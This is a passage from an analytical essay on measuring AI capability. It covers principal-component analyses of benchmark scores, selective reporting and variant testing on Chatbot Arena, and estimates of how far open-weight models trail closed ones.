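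Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies the method to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variation. All its weights are positive, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

The second component is barely larger than chance would produce. It has positive weights for benchmarks that test models as agents, for example at operating a computer, and negative weights for those that test interpreting video or very hard mathematics. The five models that rank highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest are all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI notes that this pattern matches Anthropic's reputation for focusing on agentic programming.

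Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average of its five nearest neighbours. This probably makes the scores look more regular than they are. If a model has an unusual weakness on a test that nobody ran, the filled-in score will not show it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, avoid part of this problem by testing how well different numbers of dimensions predict real scores. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and predicted the hidden ones from the rest. Two dimensions gave the smallest errors. Their final method's predictions were typically off by 4.6 percentage points. Given a model's scores on a well-chosen set of five benchmarks, it predicted the model's other published scores to within about 4 points. Like the ECI's own cross-validation,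 this test covers only scores that somebody chose to publish.

Their first dimension again has the same sign for every benchmark. The second resembles Claudiness, with Claude models in four of the top five places and competition mathematics at the opposite end. But agentic web search is at the same end as mathematics, so the two analyses did not find quite the same dimension.

Using a few dimensions to predict other results is an older idea. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced "observational scaling laws". According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Ruan and colleagues derived a few dimensions from a fixed set of standard benchmarks on which most of the models had been tested, then used those dimensions to predict performance on selected other tasks. The second and third dimensions emphasised mathematics and programming.

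Two other studies used factor analysis, a related method. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied many open models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both found a strong first dimension, as did Krakauer and Zeng and Papailiopoulos in smaller tables with no missing scores.

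| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, more models | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, more benchmarks | 11 | 7 | 78% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that factor analysis separates out the error specific to each benchmark, while principal component analysis includes it in the components. A strong first dimension still appears in all of these collections, but the reason is harder to establish.

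### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Shared growth over time can produce a strong first component even among unrelated abilities. Suppose three generations of models average 20%, 50% and 80% on both a mathematics test and a translation test. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and models that are better at mathematics are no better at translation. Across all the models, scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.86, and the first component accounts for 93% of the variation. Within a single generation it accounts for only 50%, the minimum for two tests.

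Epoch AI warns about this effect in its analysis of 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. These correlations may be weaker evidence for a general factor than they look, because some benchmarks have scores for models released many years apart, which would rank in much the same order on almost any test. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ more from those of other benchmarks.

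Krakauer tried to remove the effect by fitting a straight line of scores against release dates for each of five benchmarks, then analysing how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the general factor remains, at least among these 19 models. But other things besides release date also make a model better or worse across benchmarks. For example, companies sell large and small models at the same time, and a difference in size would still look like a difference in general ability.

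Krakauer also argues that the general factor has recently weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after about September 2024. The later group contains four models, too few to confirm a change. Those benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, which shrinks the real differences between models and makes noise a larger share of the variation.

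The cause of the correlations matters more than their strength for estimating a trend. Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on each because customers want models that can do many things.

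Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but they would support different conclusions about untested tasks. In the deep world, a rising index means that models are improving at those tasks too. In the contingent world, models improve only at what developers work on, and the index is an average over tasks that both developers and benchmark builders considered worth the effort.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may dominate because all language models start by learning to predict internet text, which may outweigh later training. On the other side, Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the amount developers spend on specialised training data stronger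 evidence, although that training might also carry over to other tasks.

### Similar tests and missing tests

A general factor can also look strong because the tests are alike. Ilić and Gignac found that it explained more of the variation among language models than the 40% to 50% it typically explains among people, and thought the similarity of their benchmarks had probably inflated the figure. They declined to call the factor general intelligence, which they would expect to cover spatial as well as verbal tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its figure of 75% as a limitation of current benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing.

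The choice of models has a similar effect. Most of the models in the table above are general-purpose language models, which their developers try to make good at many things. A program that plays only chess would get a superhuman score on one test and zero on the others. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

Models that score higher on some benchmarks tend to score lower on others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that one dimension explains only 47% of the variation, while three dimensions fit best. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate 0.89 with each other. Both correlate at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. These benchmarks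 measure how models tend to respond more than what they can do, so the results do not refute a general factor of capability, but they show that the positive correlations between benchmarks depend on which benchmarks are included.

The analyses also cannot detect an ability that no benchmark tests, or one that all current models lack. If every model scores 0% on a benchmark, the scores do not vary, so the benchmark contributes nothing to any component. Even if the first component explained 100% of the variation, it would describe only differences between these models on these tests.

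### Fitting several abilities

Including human scores in the table makes it harder to defend a single dimension of capability. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single scale can produce both patterns.

A 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI gives each test-taker, human or AI, four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for how much it depends on each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four abilities that emerged correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. This model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability model did. By its estimates, the best AI models had probably passed every group of people on the scientific tests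 by late August 2026, while human experts still led on abstract puzzles.

The data alone did not determine these four abilities. Only 6% of the table had scores, and separate runs of the fit at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs produced matching sets only after the builders assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, 4 of the 10 runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic tasks.

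The fourth ability may reflect when people ran the tests more than what the tests measure. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores for models released after mid-2024. Estimates of this ability for current models therefore come from the builders' assumptions, not from results.

*JE-IRT* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from results on individual questions, arguing that a single ability score cannot describe its 112 models. However, it found more dimensions when its method allowed more, so it does not establish how many there are.

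Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested a one-dimensional scale built for a price index of AI services that adjusts for their improving quality. The scale combines 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. A standard check for extra dimensions uses the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. If models that score higher than predicted on one benchmark also tend to do so on another, the two benchmarks share something the scale misses.

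This check needs many models with scores on both benchmarks. In Zhu's data, fewer than 8% of possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, and the table of residual correlations was too sparse to analyse. Zhu therefore leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several.

Zhu fitted a separate item-response model to each of five benchmarks with published results on individual questions. He then compared each benchmark's ranking of the AI models with the ranking on the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.728, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.098, so general capability barely predicted which models were good at them.

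That result bears on the proposal in Epoch AI's post to test whether a benchmark of something unusual follows the general factor. Chess puzzles are a plausible candidate, since few customers need a language model to solve them. But one benchmark is not enough to decide between the deep and contingent worlds, and outsiders rarely know which tasks a model was trained on.

### Errors that do not cancel

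Averaging over a large collection of benchmarks can reduce the effect of their individual flaws if the resulting errors are independent of one another. In the earlier example of 20 tests, 36% of the variation in each was specific to that test. Suppose instead that a quarter of that 36% comes from something all 20 share, such as how much practice a model has had with short questions that a program can grade.

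The average now correlates 0.93 with general ability instead of 0.99, and adding more tests of the same kind could never raise this above 0.94. The 20 tests average out errors only as well as three or four independent tests would. Two different sets of 20 tests agree slightly better than before, correlating 0.98 instead of 0.97, so agreement between sets cannot rule out an error that they share.

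A shared error can also affect the trend. If developers train more on questions that a program can grade, an index would record the resulting rise in scores as faster general progress, even if models had not improved at other work.

A few benchmarks can matter a lot. Zhu's scale, for example, depends on ten benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. On six of these, models from different years scored differently even after he adjusted for their estimated capability. Test questions leaking into training data could explain this, but there are other possible causes.

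Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it did change the distances between models and the relationship between capability and price. Under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, quality-adjusted prices were estimated to fall less than half as fast. A nearly identical ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a similar estimate of how fast something is changing.

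An average can also be correct and still mislead someone with a particular task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge that has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the longer spans are riskier. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. In the same way, a user's tasks may fall disproportionately in the gaps in a model's knowledge. Halving every span halves both figures, so in this theoretical example the average still gives the right relative improvement even though its level is wrong.

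### Predicting time horizons

The best evidence for a single capability score is that it predicts METR's time horizons, which come from outside the collection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. SWE-bench Verified alone did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but for only about ten models.

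Much of the 85% could still come from shared growth over time. If capability and the logarithm of the time horizon each correlated 0.96 with release date and had nothing else in common, capability would explain 85% of the variation. A stricter test would be whether capability predicts time horizons better than release date does, or whether it predicts them among models released within a few months of each other.

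The second test would be demanding, because the ten most capable models in the paper are within about 0.2 units of one another. By the paper's conversion, that is a factor of only about two in time horizon, compared with almost 50 for the increase in capability from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A formula could therefore do very well across several years of models and still be of little use for choosing between the current ones.

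The two measures may also share errors. Both rely heavily on tasks that a program can score, so if models are worse at other work, both measures will overstate the models' general capability, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

People also use the relationship to fill gaps in METR's results. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applies it to Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Such estimates express benchmark results in more familiar units, but they don't independently measure how long a task the models can complete.

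## The scores and model versions that developers choose to publish

The analyses so far mostly use published scores without accounting for how they were selected. But a developer usually has more results than it publishes, and often has several versions of a model. It can make a model look better by reporting only the benchmarks where the model does well, or by submitting the version that happens to score highest.

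### Which benchmarks appear in announcements

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined which benchmarks 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. They chose developers that did well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and whose models are among the notable models listed in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. Seven are American or European, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers read the main announcement of each release and recorded every benchmark in it by hand, merging different names for the same test. They found that 112 of the releases highlighted at least one benchmark. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

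Developers have few of these benchmarks in common. Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appear in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appear in only one release. About 14% appear in announcements from four or more of the 11 developers. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appears in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most common, a translated general-knowledge test called MMMLU, appears in 24.5%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and MMMLU about 6% of the time.

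The benchmarks that developers share cover a narrow range. Baack and colleagues classify 10 of the 15 most popular ones as testing mathematics at least in part. Developers of open-weight and closed models also favor different benchmarks. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ranks first in popularity among open-weight models and 14th among closed ones.

Some of this variety has innocent explanations. The releases include models that generate images, audio or video, for which a mathematics test would be pointless. The dataset also leaves out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases, so a developer may have published a score there that is missing from its announcement. The dataset records what developers highlighted, not everything they tested, so it cannot show how often they left out a bad result.

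A single year of data gives only the benchmarks' ages, so it is hard to tell how long developers keep using them. Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 28.1% dated from that year, 31.6% from 2024 and about 12% from 2023. The rest were older, including MMLU, from 2020, which was still among the ten most popular. During 2025, mathematics, programming and reasoning benchmarks became less common in announcements, while benchmarks for agents became more common.

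This turnover is one reason models from different years have few tests in common. Even AIME, which seems permanent, has new questions every year, so AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are separate entries in the dataset.

Developers also wrote some of the tests. For 36 of the 231 benchmarks, a developer that reported a score had wholly or partly created the benchmark, and more than half of these date from 2025. OpenAI highlighted 10 of its own. A company may build a test because nothing suitable exists, but it then decides which tasks represent the ability being tested.

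Developers can present the same test as evidence of different abilities. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a measure of programming, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning.

### A test for selective reporting

Outsiders cannot see withheld scores, but they can look for indirect evidence of selective reporting. If developers train models with particular benchmarks in mind, or report only the benchmarks that suit their models, models should look more capable on the benchmarks developers report than on others. Ho and colleagues checked this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by estimating each model's capability separately from each group of benchmarks.

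Ho and colleagues classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. To keep the groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared the nine that developers had reported, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, with the 10 unreported benchmarks that had scores for the most models. To put the two estimates on a common scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor. They repeated the comparison with different anchors and averaged the results.

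Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which equals 0.22 years of progress at 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues describe the difference as a sixth of a year, which is consistent with the faster rate of 0.69 units a year they estimate for the period after April 2024.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor, and measured the gap each time. The p-value, which is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across anchors and averaged 0.22. They conclude that they have no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

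With so few benchmarks, however, the test would usually miss a real gap of this size. If the gaps from random splits roughly follow a normal distribution, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counts gaps in both directions. The observed gap would then have to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap were 0.12 units, the observed gap would reach that threshold only about one time in five.

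The loose definition of "optimized-for" also tends to hide any effect of optimisation. A benchmark falls in that group for every model if a single developer reports it once, even for models whose developers ignored it. Baack and colleagues' data suggest that this is common, since most highlighted benchmarks appear in only one developer's announcements. If optimisation raised a third of the estimates by 0.36 units and left the others unchanged, the average gap would be 0.12. Training can also raise scores on benchmarks in the other group. For example, training a model to operate a computer will probably improve its score both on OSWorld, which developers report, and on OSUniverse, a similar test that they do not.

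A significant gap would also have been ambiguous, because models may really be better in the fields that developers care about and report on. The test also provides little evidence about withheld scores, because Epoch AI ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself, and those results do not depend on what developers chose to publish.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 benchmarks and publishes only the 10 results that most exceed what the model's overall capability predicts. If results typically differ from their predicted values by 10 points, as they do in Epoch AI's fit, the published ones will be about 8 points too high on average. For scores near 50% on benchmarks with a slope of 2, this would raise the estimated capability by roughly 0.15 units, which is too little for a test like this one to detect reliably.

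### How votes become ratings

Developers also choose which version of a model to show, and this choice has caused the most controversy on Chatbot Arena (started in 2023 and now called Arena). A visitor to the site types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength π_i and assumes that

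P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 75% of the time. A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, then converts them to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Leads add up, so if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if users have never compared A with C.

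This inference assumes that the contests stay the same, but users' prompts change. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on about 2 million contests and 243 models. They found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of these models to users, so those models' ratings reflect an older mix of prompts.

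Singh and colleagues simulated what happens to a ranking when a model drops out partway through. They used four models and two kinds of task, shifting gradually from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. When all four models took part throughout, the method ranked them correctly. When one dropped out halfway, the method put all four in the wrong position. The simulated models differed greatly in what they were good at (one beat another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% on the second), so the result is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how serious it is in practice.

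### Publishing the best of several variants

Several of the audit's researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the audit after learning that some developers were testing many unreleased variants there under anonymous names. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A developer could see the results, publish the variant it preferred and withdraw the others.

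Meta put a specially tuned variant of Llama 4 on the leaderboard and released a different version for download. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Testing several variants raises the published rating even if all of them are equally good, because each rating is partly luck and the developer can publish the highest. The gain depends on the number of variants and the number of votes. For a model facing opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its rating after n votes is about 347/√n points, ignoring ties and uncertainty about the opponents' ratings. This is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum number the site currently requires to list a model.

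If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain from publishing the best of N equally good variants is the standard error times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The table gives the expected gain in points.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
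|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

A gain of 22 points is equivalent to winning about 53% of contests against an equally good model. That difference in quality is small, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Publishing only the higher score would have put the model 8.5 points above the average of the two. They also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

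LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores differ by no more than the expected noise. This is correct. The intervals, about 21 points either way, imply a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But the reply does not answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the best of several results takes advantage of this noise.

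The 38-point difference between the two 32B variants is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real. When variants really differ, picking the highest-rated one selects for quality as well as luck. If a developer's variants differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each rating has a standard error of 11, the highest-rated of 10 will score about 35 points above the developer's average variant. About 27 of those points are real and 8 are luck. LMArena similarly argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The real part of the gain is legitimate if the developer then releases that variant, although "best" here means best liked by Arena's users.

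The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures. Its summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. These gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table. A gain of 100 points is therefore far too large to come from luck alone, although a developer whose variants differed a great deal could gain that much by finding a much better one.

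The calculation in the table treats the variants' luck as independent, which is reasonable when different users judge each one. On a fixed benchmark, variants of the same model answer the same questions and often make the same mistakes, so they share some of their luck and choosing the best one gains less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

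Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that this correlation is easy to get wrong. They found a correlation of about 0.90 for five variants of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, across all the individual questions in two benchmarks. By the formula, that would cut the gain to about a third. But the ranking used the average of the two benchmark scores, for which the correlation was only 0.46, and that leaves almost three quarters of the gain.

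The reason is that GSM8K, on which the variants agreed less, supplied 91% of the random variation in the average. Its score is based on 1,319 questions, so it is much noisier than MMLU's, which is based on 14,042. The correlation of 0.46 also depends on what is treated as random. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the choice of MMLU's subjects as random, instead of the choice of individual questions.

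Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there are or how strongly their scores correlate. Under different assumptions about the correlation, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. In their main scenarios, 27 correlated variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 of 394 comparisons between a model and the one ranked just below it, the difference was not significant even before allowing for hidden variants. Of the other three leads, the third-placed model's stopped being significant if its developer had tried three or more variants. Hidden selection therefore matters for only a few of these leads, because most were already too small to distinguish from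 noise.

### Access to users' prompts

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own models receives the prompts that users send to them. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The site also showed some developers' models much more often than others. Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

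Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all LMArena data and Google 19.2%. They estimate that open-weight models received 29.7% and fully open-source models another 8.9%. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mainly about definitions, since the audit's two categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

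Past prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. In the data Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

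| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's points scale, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would be a gain of about 200 points, far more than luck could produce. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's rankings. But a correlation across models may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source.

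They interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the training helped with this kind of test and little else. They may be right, but a model could become much better at answering ordinary requests without improving on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. A set of open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better check.

### Changes to the rules since 2025

LMArena's operators deny that they favoured large companies and say their rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. An earlier version of the rules, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, does allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously. LMArena (2025) stated explicitly in September that all developers may test multiple variants.

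Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site began to mark some scores as preliminary the same month. The label applies to any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, and stays until the model has collected enough new votes. New votes dilute the effect of selection because they arrive after the developer has chosen which variant to release. If the best of 27 equally good variants starts with 1,000 votes and a rating 22 points too high, 2,000 new votes reduce the error to about 7 points, and 9,000 reduce it to about 2. Excluding votes from before the release would remove this error immediately.

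By April 2026 the rules also covered models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the developer must promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, the site removes the model until it can test that version. These conditions address the kind of substitution that happened with Llama 4. The site also moved towards showing public models equally often, whereas in September 2025 it still showed higher-rated models more often.

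Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither measure. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its release. But nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

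The operators continue to change how they calculate the ratings. Since May 2026 they have counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into contests partway through. According to Arena, these chats involve longer and harder prompts, and more programming. Voters in them also favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. The operators added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for both biases, but a rise in a model's rating from before the change to after it could still reflect the new mix of prompts.

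### When selection changes a trend

If every developer's published results overstate capability by the same constant amount, the order of the models and the trend don't change. If only some developers' results overstated it by 0.12 units, their models would look about two and a half months more advanced relative to the others than they are. The trend would still be right as long as those developers held the lead as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. But if the overstatement grew from zero in 2023 to 0.12 units in 2025, it would add 0.06 units a year to the measured trend. A true rate of 0.49 units a year would then look like 0.55, about 12% faster.

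Publishing the best of several variants affects a trend mainly when the practice begins. Going from one variant to 27 adds about 22 points to a developer's first rating, but doubling the number to 54 adds only about 3 more. The practice can determine which of two similar models leads at launch, and it could distort a trend over a few months, but it cannot keep adding to measured progress year after year. It has no direct effect on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not use Arena ratings.

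Training on users' prompts could distort a trend for longer, because a developer can collect more prompts for each new model. If the leading developers trained on them, part of the long-run rise in Arena ratings would come from adapting to the site's users. Singh and colleagues think developers probably do train on this data, but their evidence does not show how much any developer does so.

Selective reporting can also exaggerate a trend, even if it doesn't become more common, when developers publish the scores that improved most. Suppose a developer tests a new model and its predecessor on ten benchmarks, and the gains average 5 points with a standard deviation of 4. If the developer announces only the three largest gains, readers will see an average gain of about 9 points. If it does the same at the next release with three different benchmarks, anyone who adds up the announced gains will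 overstate progress by about 4 points per release. Developers could prevent this by committing to a list of benchmarks before the first release.

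## How far open-weight models lag, according to different evaluators

Evaluators with no model to promote still have to choose tasks, models and settings. The effect of those choices is clearest when several evaluators answer the same question, such as how many months the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) trail the best closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to ten.

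How far open-weight models lag matters for policy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, treats the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead China.

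### From a score gap to a time gap

Evaluators usually measure the lag from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

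Measuring the lag by looking back doesn't account for how far ahead the newest closed model is. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, but Kimi's lag would still be 93 days if it scored 340 or 400. Nor does this lag measure how long open-weight models will take to reach 368, which will be known only when one of them does.

Closed models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in a table that Epoch AI published in May. The first closed model to beat that score, Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), came out five months earlier. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so if Kimi K2.6 had scored two points less, its lag would have been more than eight months. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range it would have been at least eight months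 behind, and at the top it would have been ahead of every closed model then publicly available. The lag is probably less uncertain than this range implies, because the intervals for neighbouring models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that they share much of their error.

Another method is to divide the score gap by the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months, between January and May 2026. But it also estimates that the leading models gain 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, and they came out more than eight months apart. Looking back for the first closed model that matched or beat an open one tends to give a shorter lag, because that closed model usually scores higher than the open one. If closed models had improved smoothly,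 they would have passed the open model's score some time earlier.

*How far behind are open models*, a study from spring 2026, uses a third method. It sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. An open model that crosses several thresholds at once can therefore add several gaps. For example, a score of about 40% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would have added one gap of five months and another of eight or nine. Measuring only how much earlier a closed model first reached that score would give just the five-month gap, so the threshold method tends to produce longer lags from the same results.

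### Two models, several evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them for their results. Two of them, the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, have unpublished questions. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

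CAISI estimates ability with the same equation as Epoch AI's index, but applies it to individual questions and gives them all the same slope. It weights each field equally and converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. CAISI then fits one trend line to the record-setting American models and another to the Chinese ones, and the American line is about eight months ahead. This is a gap between countries, but the leading Chinese models CAISI has tested are open-weight.

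The measured lag depends heavily on which fields are included. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older, on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, but trailed it by 14 points on hacking, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. An evaluator with only mathematics and science tests would have found little or no gap, partly because the mathematics tests are nearly saturated, with both models scoring above 90%.

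In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied much the same method to a newer Chinese model. AISI tested both models on hacking, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimated their lags from their Intelligence Index scores. The table gives each model's lag at release, in months, including the lags implied by the developers' own comparisons.

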